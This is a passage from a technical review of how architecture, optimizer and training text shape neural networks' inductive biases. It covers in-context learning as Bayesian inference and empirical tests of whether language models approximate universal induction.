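Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proves an error bound for an ideal learner that starts with a uniform prior over weights and updates it by Bayes' rule. Choose any weight setting $w^*$ and a tolerance of $\epsilon$ bits. Let $2^{-C}$ be the fraction of the weight space in which the network's log probabilities stay within $\epsilon$ of those for $w^*$ on every possible input. Then over $N$ predictions,

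$$L_{\text{Bayes}} \le L_{w^*} + C + N\epsilon,$$

where $L$ is the expected total log loss. This is the dominance argument again. The weight settings close to $w^*$ make up $2^{-C}$ of the prior, and none of them loses more than $\epsilon$ extra bits per prediction.

Suppose $C$ is a million bits, $\epsilon$ is 0.001, and there are a billion predictions. The learner's total loss then exceeds that of $w^*$ by at most two million bits, or 0.002 bits per prediction.

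The bound holds even if the inputs come from different sources. If a learner sees only outdoor photographs of animals and then has to classify indoor ones, the bound covers both stages together. But the bound is useful only if $w^*$ does well on both kinds of photograph, and the learner may lose all $C$ bits after the change. As with the dialect letters, a learner can have a small average loss and still predict very poorly on a rare or new kind of input.

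Scherlis and Belrose give an idea of how large $C$ can be. They estimate that random initialization would produce a network that behaves almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, about once in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ draws. That corresponds to 1.2 billion bits, or 0.12 bits per token over a corpus of ten billion tokens. Bushnaq's $C$ could be much larger, because it requires similar behavior on every input, while their estimate requires it only on average over a dataset.

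*Proof idea*, Bushnaq's earlier sketch, proposes a connection between the volume of a function's weight settings and the length of a program that computes it. The sketch considers transformers that repeatedly feed their output back into their input. Some layers could simulate a universal computer with limited time and memory, while others store its program. A shorter program leaves more weights free to vary without affecting the output, so it occupies a larger volume of weight settings. A uniform prior over weights would then favor short programs.

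A commenter objected that storing programs in weights does not by itself establish this connection. In the standard theory, program length enters through a choice of prior, and with continuous weights the prior has only a minor effect when data is plentiful. Bushnaq answered that the architecture itself produces the preference for shorter programs, because unused program bits become unused weights. The commenter accepted that this could give an upper limit on a function's complexity for the network. The true complexity might be much lower if the network can compute the function more easily than by simulating a computer.

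In Bushnaq's first construction, the number of bits needed for each program bit also grew with the width of the network. When each program bit takes several bits, a program's prior probability falls much faster with its length than it does under universal induction.

The 2025 post divides the claimed equivalence into two conjectures. Bushnaq expects that universal induction with limited resources can match Bayesian learning on a network, because a program can simulate the network. He thinks the converse, that Bayesian learning on a network can match universal induction over programs, is probably false for arbitrary architectures. A family of polynomials counts as a "network" under the post's definition, and there is no reason to expect a uniform prior over polynomials to resemble one over programs. Bushnaq tried to prove the converse for transformers that write out intermediate steps, but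 found it harder than expected.

Even a proof would apply to an ideal Bayesian learner rather than to gradient descent. Bushnaq illustrates the difference with parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of certain input bits are ones. A very short program computes the answer, and a Bayesian learner can find that program, but gradient descent can't reliably do so.

### The same text with different architectures

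Kang, Thukral and Kim (2026) tested how much an architecture's bias affects a language model that has already read billions of words. In *Attention Function as an Intrinsic Inductive Bias*, they changed one component of GPT-2. In a transformer, units called attention heads collect information from earlier tokens and give each token a weight. The standard softmax rule makes these weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. A sigmoid rule sets each weight independently.

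Kang and colleagues trained five versions of a model with 124 million parameters and 12 heads per layer, of which 0, 3, 6, 9 or all 12 used the sigmoid rule. All five versions started from the same initial weights and were trained on the same text in the same order, taken from a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, which fix the random choices in training.

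The table compares the two pure versions by perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 20 means the text is as hard to predict as a uniform choice among 20 tokens. The last column converts the difference between the two versions to bits.

| Text | All softmax | All sigmoid | Extra loss of sigmoid, bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Held-out OpenWebText** | 21.26 | 21.79 | 0.04 |
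| **News** | 24.47 | 24.81 | 0.02 |
| **Tweets** | 133.65 | 152.92 | 0.19 |
| **Novels** | 37.52 | 36.98 | −0.02 |
| **Computer code** | 14.40 | 11.67 | −0.30 |
| **Medical papers (PubMed)** | 64.29 | 47.24 | −0.44 |
| **Scientific papers (arXiv)** | 104.98 | 76.86 | −0.45 |

The difference on arXiv papers is about 13 times as large as on text like the training data, and in the opposite direction. It is also far larger than the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of less than 3 perplexity points for either version.

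Kang and colleagues suggest that softmax suits short texts in which a few tokens matter most, while sigmoid suits long technical texts with relevant information spread throughout. They arrived at this idea after seeing the results, and two of the 15 kinds of text do not fit it, but the measured differences do not depend on this explanation. The architecture's bias had a considerable effect where training text was scarce and almost none where it was plentiful, as expected from Bayesian updating.

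Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, found effects on the training domain as well. They trained more than 6,000 small models on seven datasets of ordinary prose, code and mathematics. They changed the activation functions, the simple curves that a network applies to its intermediate values. They first adjusted these curves to suit one dataset, then froze them and used them in new models trained from scratch, sometimes on a different dataset.

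Curves tuned to the target dataset almost always outperformed the standard ones. Curves tuned to English web pages also worked well on children's stories, and did about as well as standard ones on mathematics. Curves tuned to mathematics did worse than standard ones on prose and code. When Teney and colleagues scrambled the order of the tokens before tuning, the curves worked very badly, so good curves depend on the structure of the text, not just on token frequency.

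This experiment also blurs the line between the two priors. The curves are part of the final model's architecture, but they contain 128 numbers learned from a dataset in the first phase, so the model's inductive bias includes some information about text.

Researchers can vary the optimizer while keeping the text and architecture fixed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast it gets there. Most recent comparisons involve Adam, which rescales each weight's update separately, and Muon, which treats a layer's weights as a matrix and makes the update equally strong in all the directions in which the gradient acts.

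Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, used each optimizer to train GPT-2-style models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on the same web text. The models trained with Muon predicted corrupted text better. However, they compared the models after the same amount of training rather than at the same loss. Muon learns nearly twice as fast, so part of its advantage on corrupted text may reflect better learning of ordinary text. They prove a difference at equal loss only for a simplified classification problem with a one-layer network.

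*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) suggests that optimizers differ in their inductive bias. Ordinary gradient descent tends to learn simple features first, whereas Muon learns all features at the same time. An optimizer that favors simple features can do better when some features predict the answer only in the training data, so neither tendency is best for all data. Randomly sampling weights would not reveal this difference, because it involves no optimizer.

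### The same architecture with different text

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) varied both the training text and the architecture. They trained a Llama-style transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 420 million parameters. Mamba keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention heads. The training texts were educational web pages, general web pages, and a mixture called The Pile with its copyrighted parts removed.

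Differences in final scores are weak evidence of different biases if one model has simply trained for longer than another. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore saved hundreds of versions of each model during training and plotted each version's loss on one kind of text against its loss on another. More training moves a model along its curve, while a change in what it learns for a given loss moves the whole curve.

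"LLMs on the Line: Data Determines Loss-to-Loss Scaling Laws" mainly compares models' loss on general text with their average loss on the correct answers to nine sets of test questions. Changing the training text greatly shifted the curves relating the two losses, and even removing duplicate documents from The Pile shifted them slightly. Replacing Llama with Mamba while keeping the text fixed made very little difference, as did changing the model's size or the optimizer's settings. The paper suggests that common architectures may have very similar inductive biases.

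This is good evidence that text matters more than the choice between current architectures for the kinds of question in these tests. It does not contradict the results of Kang and colleagues, because the sigmoid model did better on some kinds of text and worse on others, and an average over many tests can hide such differences. The nine sets are mostly everyday reasoning and school subjects in plain English, whereas the attention rule had its largest effects on scientific papers.

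Mayilvahanan and colleagues also included models that other developers had released, which are harder to interpret. If a transformer trained on The Pile differs from a Mamba model trained on web pages, the text or the architecture could explain the difference, or the architecture might matter only for one of the texts. They therefore compared only models that matched on two of three factors: text, architecture and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens).

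Models matched on three factors can still differ in a fourth. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared tokenizers, some released models lay well away from the curve of the newly trained ones. Those released models used the same weights to read and predict tokens, while the new models used separate weights. The researchers name this difference as a possible explanation but did not test it. Tokenizers also complicate the distinction between a learner's inductive bias and its training data, because developers usually build them from a sample of text. Kang and colleagues, for example, built theirs from OpenWebText, so every version of their model already reflected that text before training began.

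Goldblum and colleagues compared random and trained GPT-2, an extreme case of holding the architecture fixed while varying the text, since the random model had seen none. Training strengthened the preference for simple strings. Because the architecture and the text both favored simplicity, the comparison cannot show which would have more influence if they conflicted.

### Equal loss and different extrapolation

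Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when different values of it would produce the same data, so no amount of data can show which value is correct. A network's weights are non-identifiable in a harmless way, because many weight settings compute the same function. Different *functions* can also have the same loss, as the shared-rate and separate-rate learners did, and this matters more.

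Mészáros and colleagues trained networks on artificial languages and found that networks with similar loss differed in how they continued prompts that cannot occur in those languages, such as bbaab. Low loss on a language does not reliably predict "rule extrapolation", which is whether a model still follows the language's other rules after a prompt has broken one of them.

Real text seldom excludes a context completely, but the problem is nearly as serious for rare contexts. Suppose passages resembling arXiv papers make up one token in 10,000 of the training text. The difference of 0.45 bits per token between the two attention rules on those passages would then change the average loss by only 0.000045 bits. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, changing the random seed alone changed the softmax model's average loss by about 0.001 bits, more than twenty times as much. A developer who compared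 only average losses would not notice the difference.

The version with three sigmoid heads and nine softmax heads matched the pure softmax version more closely, with the same perplexity of 21.26 on held-out OpenWebText. On arXiv papers its perplexity was 100.84, compared with 104.98 for the pure softmax version, a difference of about 0.06 bits per token. That is much smaller than the difference between the pure versions and not much larger than the variation between seeds. Models with equal loss can extrapolate very differently, but a small change in architecture doesn't guarantee that they will.

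Random seeds alone produce some divergence. The five pure softmax models had the same architecture, optimizer and training corpus, but the standard deviation of their perplexity was about 0.05% of the average on held-out web text, 2.6% on arXiv papers and 10% on legal text. Some of what a model predicts on unfamiliar text therefore depends on its particular training run, and "the inductive bias of transformers" and "the distribution of human text" are too general to predict that part.

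Separating these influences off-distribution would require at least two architectures, each trained on two different texts with several seeds. Researchers would compare models with equal loss on their own training text, using prompts unlike either text. If changing the text changed the answers in the same way for both architectures, the text alone would be enough to describe the effect on those prompts. If it changed the answers for only one architecture, as in the two-context example, the effect would depend on both the text and the architecture.

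## How the training text becomes the prior for later learning

In-context learning, like any other learning, starts from prior expectations. If pretraining has gone well, these expectations match the frequencies of the training text, which follows from the log loss alone.

### Why the lowest loss requires Bayesian prediction

Suppose a corpus contains 1,280 records of coin flips. In 128 of them (10%), every flip is heads. The other 1,152 come from a fair coin, and the records aren't labeled by type. A model reads five heads at the start of a record and has to predict the sixth flip.

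All 128 of the all-heads records begin with five heads, and so do about 36 of the fair-coin records, since a fair coin gives five heads in a row once in 32 tries. Of these 164 records, 146 have a sixth head, counting all 128 all-heads records and half of the 36 fair-coin ones. A model minimizes its log loss by matching this frequency, so its best forecast for a sixth head is 146/164, or 0.89.

Bayes' rule gives the same number. The prior probabilities are 0.1 for all-heads records and 0.9 for the other kind, and the likelihoods of five heads are 1 and 1/32. The posterior probability of an all-heads record is therefore 0.78, and the forecast is 0.78 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 0.89. If all-heads records made up half of the corpus, the forecast after the same five flips would be 0.985.

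Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive the general result. Let $P(\theta)$ be the share of training sequences that come from source $\theta$, and $P(x \mid \theta)$ the probability that this source produces the string $x$. The training data as a whole then have the distribution

$$\xi(x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta).$$

A predictor's average log loss depends only on $\xi$, and the predictor that equals $\xi$ has the lowest loss. Its probability for the next symbol $a$ is

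$$\xi(a \mid x) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, \theta), \qquad P(\theta \mid x) \propto P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta).$$

This is a Bayesian mixture over the sources. During pretraining, $P(\theta)$ is the frequency of source $\theta$ in the data. When the trained model later reads a prompt, the same number acts as the prior probability that the prompt comes from source $\theta$.

By the dominance argument, this predictor's total loss on text from source $\theta$ exceeds that of a predictor given the source by at most $-\log_2 P(\theta)$ bits. This limit is 3.3 bits for the all-heads records and 20 bits for a source that supplies one document in a million. Under universal induction, the corresponding limit is the length of the source's program. The two limits can differ greatly, because a source with a very short program may be rare or absent in human text. They agree if the training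 sequences are the outputs of random programs, an example that Ortega and colleagues give.

In 2021, Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian inference of this kind, in which the prompt helps the model locate a concept it learned in pretraining. But the derivation does not require the network to represent any list of sources. We could divide a corpus by writer, genre or topic, and each division would give the same $\xi$ and therefore the same optimal predictions.

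*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) states that a real network reaches this optimum only if some setting of its weights can represent the mixture and training fully converges to it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) adds that the predictor needs a memory, since its forecasts depend on earlier parts of the sequence. Genewein and colleagues expect language models to come closer to the Bayesian ideal as they improve, but list limited data, imperfect optimization and off-distribution inputs as reasons a model might fall short.

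### What a prompt can do to the prior

Genewein and colleagues also studied which expectations a prompt can produce. They trained small networks on sequences of 100 coin flips, from coins with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the ideal predictor was Laplace's rule. They then looked for the prompts that would make a network predict best on a narrower set of coins.

If the target is a single coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a long enough prompt will make the predictor match it. After 100 heads and 400 tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 101/502, or 0.201, and a few more flips hardly change it. Prompting fails when the target is an equal mixture of coins with 20% and 80% heads. A uniform prior over biases always leads to a posterior with a single peak, so no sequence of flips can leave the predictor undecided between those two values while excluding everything in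 between. Further training of the weights did make the predictor match the mixture.

They also tried "soft prompts", lists of numbers that are fed directly into the network and need not correspond to any token. A soft prompt of length six worked better than any sequence of six flips, and soft prompts even made untrained networks predict well. Soft prompts still failed on the mixture of two coins. The Bayesian derivation does not explain why they are so effective, because such inputs never occur in training.

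Another limit is that a source $\theta$ that never occurs in training has $P(\theta) = 0$, so its posterior probability stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. Suppose the training data include only coins with 30% and 60% heads, and a prompt then shows 90 heads in 100 flips. The predictor with the lowest training loss would forecast heads with probability 0.60, because the 60% coin is the closest one it allows for. Laplace's rule would give 91/102, or about 0.89. Which of these predictors a trained network resembles depends on its inductive bias and has to be tested empirically.

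### A network with a broader prior than its data

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, tested this with a problem in which both ideal predictors are known exactly. Each training sequence contained up to 16 examples, each with eight random numbers and a target, which was a weighted sum of those numbers plus noise. The eight weights defined a task. They stayed the same throughout a sequence, and the transformer had to infer them from the examples.

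The researchers drew the weights for a fixed list of tasks from a bell curve and trained a model only on those tasks, with new examples each time. One ideal predictor assumes that every sequence comes from a task on the list. It averages the listed tasks according to how well each fits the examples so far, and no predictor has a lower training loss. The other ideal predictor, which is best for new tasks, is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that here amounts to assuming a task's weights could be anything the bell curve produces.

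With up to about 64 tasks on the list, the transformer closely matched the predictor based only on the list, doing very well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones. With longer lists, it began to outperform that predictor on new tasks, but its training loss stayed higher than it could have been. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, training on more sequences per task brought the transformer closer to the list-based predictor. Above the threshold, more sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, even though the list was still finite and every task on it had already appeared thousands of times.

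Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer had merely memorized a long list of tasks imprecisely. They replaced each task on the list with a small cloud of similar tasks and chose the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed predictions based on this blurred list.

When the researchers drew the tasks from a differently shaped distribution, the transformer matched the best predictor for that distribution instead, which shows that the architecture was not simply supplying a bell curve of its own. So the learner's bias led it to treat the listed tasks as a sample from a wider distribution, and the tasks determined the shape of that broader prior.

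Other changes to the learner moved the threshold. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered it. A smaller transformer had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. The threshold also rose from roughly 16,000 to 33,000 to 66,000 tasks as the number of weights per task went from 8 to 16 to 32. This is much slower than the growth in the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space, which is exponential.

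Ortega and colleagues attribute a learner's inductive biases to repeated exposure to tasks. These experiments support that explanation for the prior over tasks, but something else must determine whether the network generalizes to tasks it wasn't trained on.

### Memorizing or generalizing

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains the threshold as a trade-off between loss and complexity. It calls the two ideal predictors memorizing and generalizing. The memorizing predictor has the lower training loss, but describing it requires the whole list of tasks, which the generalizing predictor doesn't need.

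They treat pretraining as Bayesian updating over these two predictors, with a prior that favors the simpler one. After $N$ training steps, the log odds in favor of memorizing are

$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - (K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta} - K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})\ln 2.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss. $K_{\text{mem}}$ and $K_{\text{gen}}$ are the predictors' complexities, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each requires. They fit the constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the behavior of trained transformers. The transformer's forecast should then be an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted according to $\eta$.

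Early in training the complexity term dominates, so the network generalizes. The evidence for memorizing then grows, but more slowly than $N$. If $\alpha$ were 1/2, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the training needed before the network switches to memorizing. A longer list increases the complexity term and also shrinks $\Delta L$, because the two predictors make more similar forecasts. The switch can therefore come so late that nobody observes it.

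Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on a classification problem, and on drawing balls from urns, where the generalizing predictor is a version of Laplace's rule. In the regression experiments, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the transformers' predictions, and it fit similarly well in the other two settings. Wurgaft and colleagues mention that two other recent theoretical studies, by Carroll and colleagues and by Elmoznino and colleagues, started from different assumptions and also arrived at a trade-off between loss and complexity.

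The form of this prior comes from universal induction, but a weight of $2^{-K}$ penalized complexity much too heavily to match the transformers, so the exponent $\beta$ was necessary. In three of the classification conditions, the researchers also had to adjust the complexity measure by multiplying the code length of the generalizing predictor by five. The results are good evidence for some preference for simplicity, but not for the exact weights of the universal mixture. Wider networks needed a smaller $\beta$ and memorized more, which fits the earlier finding that larger capacity can raise the threshold.

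The two groups disagree about what happens in very long training. Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the threshold a transformer keeps approaching ridge regression, and they saw no change in the small transformer's threshold when they quadrupled its training. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance to both predictors and found that transformers above the threshold were also approaching the memorizing predictor, and faster than they were approaching ridge regression. They think the transformers would probably end up memorizing. But they did not observe this for the longest lists, and in their runs with a constant learning rate the drift towards memorizing often leveled off early.

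Raventós and colleagues describe the generalizing behavior as non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for the list of training tasks, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues consider it approximately Bayesian once the prior over predictors is included. The latter account contains the two priors that are often confused in this subject. The inductive bias weights the two predictors, and each predictor has its own prior over tasks, which it gets from the data.

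Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a text corpus into tasks or count them, so nobody knows where a language model falls on this scale. A model with a human-data prior might allow only for the kinds of writer in its corpus, or also for similar kinds that never appeared there.

### Measuring a trained model's prior

A single forecast reveals little about a prior, because two priors can give the same forecast but lead to opposite updates on the same evidence, as with the urns of red and white balls.

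Zhu and Griffiths, in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, recover the whole distribution with a method that psychologists developed for people. To find a model's prior over men's lifespans, they proceed as follows:

1. They tell the model a man's current age and ask how long he will live.
2. They draw a new age at random between 1 and the model's answer.
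3. They ask about a man of that age, and repeat.

In their illustration, the model is given an age of 20 and predicts a lifespan of 65. The next age drawn is 51, the model predicts 78, and the process repeats. Let $h$ be the lifespan and $d$ the age. If $h$ has the distribution $p(h)$ and the experimenter draws $d$ from $p(d \mid h)$, then a model that draws its next answer from $p(h \mid d)$ will again produce answers distributed as $p(h)$. The chain therefore settles at the prior, whatever age it starts from.

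Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, and compared the results with earlier experiments on people. For coins, most of the model's prior lay near 0% and 100% heads, and the human prior had a similar shape. For lifespans, film revenues, poem lengths and three other everyday quantities, the model's most common answers matched people's, although its answers were often less varied.

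The reigns of the pharaohs were an exception. People overestimate their length, apparently because they apply modern lifespans to ancient Egypt, while GPT-4's answers were closer to the truth. Text about Egypt contains facts that most people do not know, so a prior learned from text can differ from the intuitions of the people who wrote it.

The researchers measured GPT-4's prior for how strongly one thing causes another, then tested it by using it to predict the model's answers to new questions about causes. The measured prior was only a modest improvement over a uniform prior. For causes that produce an effect, its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for the uniform prior. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, though the uniform prior had a slightly smaller average error.

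The method assumes that the model samples its answers from a Bayesian posterior and uses the same likelihoods as the experimenter. If the model tends to give its single best guess instead, the resulting distribution will be too narrow, which might explain why GPT-4's answers varied less than people's. The comparison for everyday quantities was made by eye because the human data were available only as graphs. GPT-4 Turbo was also trained further after pretraining, so its priors cannot be attributed to human text alone.

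### How quickly a prompt overrides the prior

For an exact Bayesian, a prior that counts as ten imaginary coin flips still counts as ten after a thousand real ones. The open models that Gupta and colleagues tested gave the prior less weight with each new flip. In the rule that best fit their forecasts, each flip multiplied the weight of everything earlier, including the prior, by a constant $\gamma$. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, $\gamma$ was 0.88, so the prior kept only 28% of its weight after ten flips, and all the earlier flips together never counted for more than about eight new ones. For OLMoE, $\gamma$ was 0.33, so its forecasts depended almost entirely on the last two or three flips.

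This forgetting also helps explain why the forecasts were still inexact after a hundred flips, but it is not necessarily a mistake. Gupta and colleagues fitted $\gamma$ on sequences in which the coin changed from 75% to 25% heads halfway through, and it makes sense to discount old flips if the coin might change. A model trained on documents that often shift in subject or style might reasonably have learned to do so.

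*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters on coins with a fixed probability of heads. It compared their forecasts after each of 100 flips with those of Laplace's rule. Smaller models often stayed too close to 1/2. Larger models distinguished the coins better but frequently gave probabilities near 0 or 1 when the evidence supported more moderate ones.

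A prior like the one Zhu and Griffiths found, with most of its weight near 0% and 100% heads, would cause overshooting after a few flips. It would make almost no difference after a hundred flips with many of each outcome, so overshooting that late would have to come from the updating. The smaller models' forecasts also depended on whether the flips arrived one at a time in a conversation or all in one prompt, although under Laplace's rule only the numbers of heads and tails matter.

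### Pretrained weights as a bias for further training

When developers continue training a model on new data, the old data influence the result through the starting weights. No theorem comparable to the one for prompts covers this case, so the evidence is experimental.

In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) took models trained on text, gave them a new input layer for images, and trained them to classify pictures. They compared these with identical networks that started from random weights. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, pretraining on text raised test accuracy from 58.0% to 60.4% for GPT-2 and from 49.3% to 64.7% for the larger Llama 3.2 1B.

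Another result suggests that pretraining on language helped with vision at least partly by giving gradient descent an easier starting point. Luo and Shen assigned random labels to the images in CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. The pretrained GPT-2 learned 93.9% of these labels, while the network that started from random weights learned only 34.2%. Random labels follow no rule, so this advantage cannot come from a preference for the right rule. Without a comparison with networks pretrained on something other than language, these results do not show that language contains knowledge useful for vision, or even that the content of the text mattered.

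Experiments in the opposite direction provide that kind of comparison by training a network briefly on artificial data that contain no language, then pretraining it on text as usual. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used grids of cells in which each cell repeatedly changes its state according to its neighbors. A small neural network with random weights set the rule for these changes, and the rule differed for each training sequence. The model could therefore predict the next state only by inferring the rule from earlier states, as in the mixture derivation.

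A model with 3 billion parameters trained first on 164 million tokens of artificial data, then on 98 billion tokens of educational web text. The artificial data made up less than 0.2% of the total but reduced the final perplexity by about 6%, or 0.09 bits per token, and the improvement lasted throughout training. In a test with a different collection of web text, the artificial data worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary language. Most of the benefit came through the attention layers.

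*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) explores training on artificial grammars, music, protein sequences and cellular automata. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) uses data from simple algorithms and finds that the benefits persist after later training on specific tasks.

An earlier explanation was that artificial languages with nested brackets bias a network towards grammar. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, tested this explanation on models with between 500 million and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model for 500 steps on sequences of interleaved brackets, then on at least 21 billion tokens of text. They tried 12 combinations of three smaller model sizes and four collections of text. Nine of these gained at least 0.6 points on a set of ten standard tests, and the average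 gain among the nine was 1.6 points. Most combinations were run only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Using ordinary text for the same 500 steps made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from extra training alone.

However, the models that did better on the tests were not consistently better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues found gains only from artificial tasks that made the models better at retrieving something from much earlier in the text, such as a list of nouns. The brackets probably taught the models a way of using context rather than anything specific to language.

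The benefit also depended on the later training text. It was about the same when that text contained 13 times as much mathematics, but it fell sharply when the researchers removed web pages from the mixture.

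## Tests of whether text-trained models perform universal induction on new sequences

When a prompt contains a sequence unlike anything in the training text, a model that performs universal induction should favor continuations that shorter programs can produce, whereas a model with a human-data prior should favor continuations that are more likely in human text.

Suppose a prompt begins 0, 1, 1, 2, and each new number is the remainder when the sum of the previous two is divided by 3. The sequence continues 0, 2, 2, 1 and then repeats from the start. On a web page, the number after 0, 1, 1, 2 would very likely be 3, because these are the first Fibonacci numbers. Universal induction may also predict 3 at first, but its total loss stays below the length in bits of a short program that prints the sequence, or below a slightly higher limit if it has read a corpus first. A model that kept predicting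 whatever usually follows these digits on web pages would keep adding to its loss for as long as the sequence lasted.

Real models are unlikely to do that badly. Human text contains many repeated blocks, and a model trained on it learns to continue them, so success on a repetitive sequence is compatible with both slogans. A more informative test measures how the total loss grows on long sequences that have short programs but that people rarely write.

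### Networks trained on the output of random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) trained networks directly for universal induction. They generated random programs for a simple universal computer, ran them, and trained the networks to predict the output. The programs correspond to the sources in the mixture derivation, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss is the universal mixture.

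Some programs never stop, so the researchers limited program length, the number of steps and output length. They proved that the frequencies of strings in a growing sample converge to a bounded version of the mixture, which approaches $M$ as the limits rise. A network converges to $M$ too if it can represent these frequencies and its training method finds them, but the researchers call both conditions unrealistic. They also note that the network's inductive bias matters much less if data is assumed to be unlimited.

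In practice, the networks trained on a limited sample of 64 million sequences (500,000 steps of 128 sequences each). If fair coin flips supplied the programs, a particular 40-bit program would have about one chance in 17,000 of appearing in that sample. A network must therefore predict such a program's output by generalizing from other programs. Grau-Moya and colleagues instead drew their programs from a skewed distribution, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs and still gives a universal mixture, but most programs of moderate length would be missing from that sample too.

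Their computer had seven instructions and printed up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Larger networks had lower losses, and losses were higher on sequences generated by longer programs. All the networks had losses below an upper bound on $M$'s loss, which the researchers calculated from the length of each program after deleting redundant instructions. That bound is loose, so the result does not show how close the networks came to $M$.

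The researchers then tested these networks on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, and on sources in which the probability of the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits. Transformers transferred best to the algorithmic tasks, though the gain in accuracy was small. LSTMs, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory, transferred best to the bit sources. The baseline was a predictor that guesses uniformly, so the results show that networks learn something reusable from random programs, but not that they learn more than they would from text.

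Large transformers and LSTMs trained directly on the variable-memory sources matched the exact Bayesian predictor on sequences of 256 symbols, the length used in training, but the transformers failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* suggests that they failed because of how transformers encode positions, since these networks had never processed positions beyond 256. The exact predictor works at any length. The transformers' failure is relevant to universal induction because the guarantee that distinguishes universal induction is a limit on total loss over sequences of any length.

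*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) follows a similar plan. A new small random program with a memory generates each training sequence, so the model can lower its loss only by inferring the program from the earlier tokens. In both projects, the researchers put the broad prior into the training data. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that human text suits the tasks people care about, whereas random programs may give those tasks little probability. They suggest that the in-context learning of language models could be a sign of approximate universal induction, but they did not test a text-trained model.

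### How a good average can hide a bad prediction

Even a network trained on program outputs might predict some short programs very badly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculated how badly. Let $\xi$ be a mixture that gives source $\mu$ the weight $w$, and let $\rho$ be a trained predictor whose expected total loss on data from $\xi$ is at most $\eta$ bits above the minimum. On data from $\mu$, the predictor's expected squared errors add up to at most

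$$1.1\left(\log_2\frac{1}{w} + \frac{\eta}{w}\right).$$

The first term is the familiar loss from having to identify the source. The second is the loss from imperfect training, which is proportional to $1/w$ and so can be very large for a rare source.

Li and Teng show that errors of this size can occur. Suppose the opening symbols of a sequence have a probability of $2^{-30}$ under the mixture, and a perfect predictor is altered so that, after this opening, it gives each of the next million bits of the sequence a probability of 1/2. Each altered prediction adds at most one bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the average total loss rises by at most $10^6 \times 2^{-30}$, or about 0.001 bits, which nobody would notice in the training loss. But on this sequence, the predictor does no better than chance for a million bits, even if a 30-bit program prints the sequence.

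If we instead average over all sources in proportion to their weights, the extra squared error is at most $0.69\,\eta$. Li and Teng suggest this is why models do well on benchmarks, which average over many tasks, but fail on particular rare tasks. They also prove that if a family of sources makes up a share $\lambda$ of the training data, the corresponding error term for that family is proportional to $\eta/\lambda$. Developers could therefore improve the guarantee for short programs by adding the outputs of such programs to the training text, which otherwise contains very few.

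### GPT-2 on program outputs

Wyeth (2025) tested whether models trained on text can predict the output of random programs, the converse of Grau-Moya and colleagues' experiment. He took 10,000 binary sequences from an adapted version of their generator and gave them to GPT-2 models of several sizes as zeros and ones separated by commas. He ignored any probability the models gave to other tokens and rescaled the rest.

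The baselines were a transformer trained on such sequences and Markov models fitted to a separate 10,000 samples. A Markov model predicts each symbol from a fixed number of preceding ones. The purpose-trained transformer had the lowest total loss, but not by much, and every GPT-2 model beat the Markov models easily. Larger GPT-2 models weren't consistently better than smaller ones, though they seemed slightly better on long sequences.

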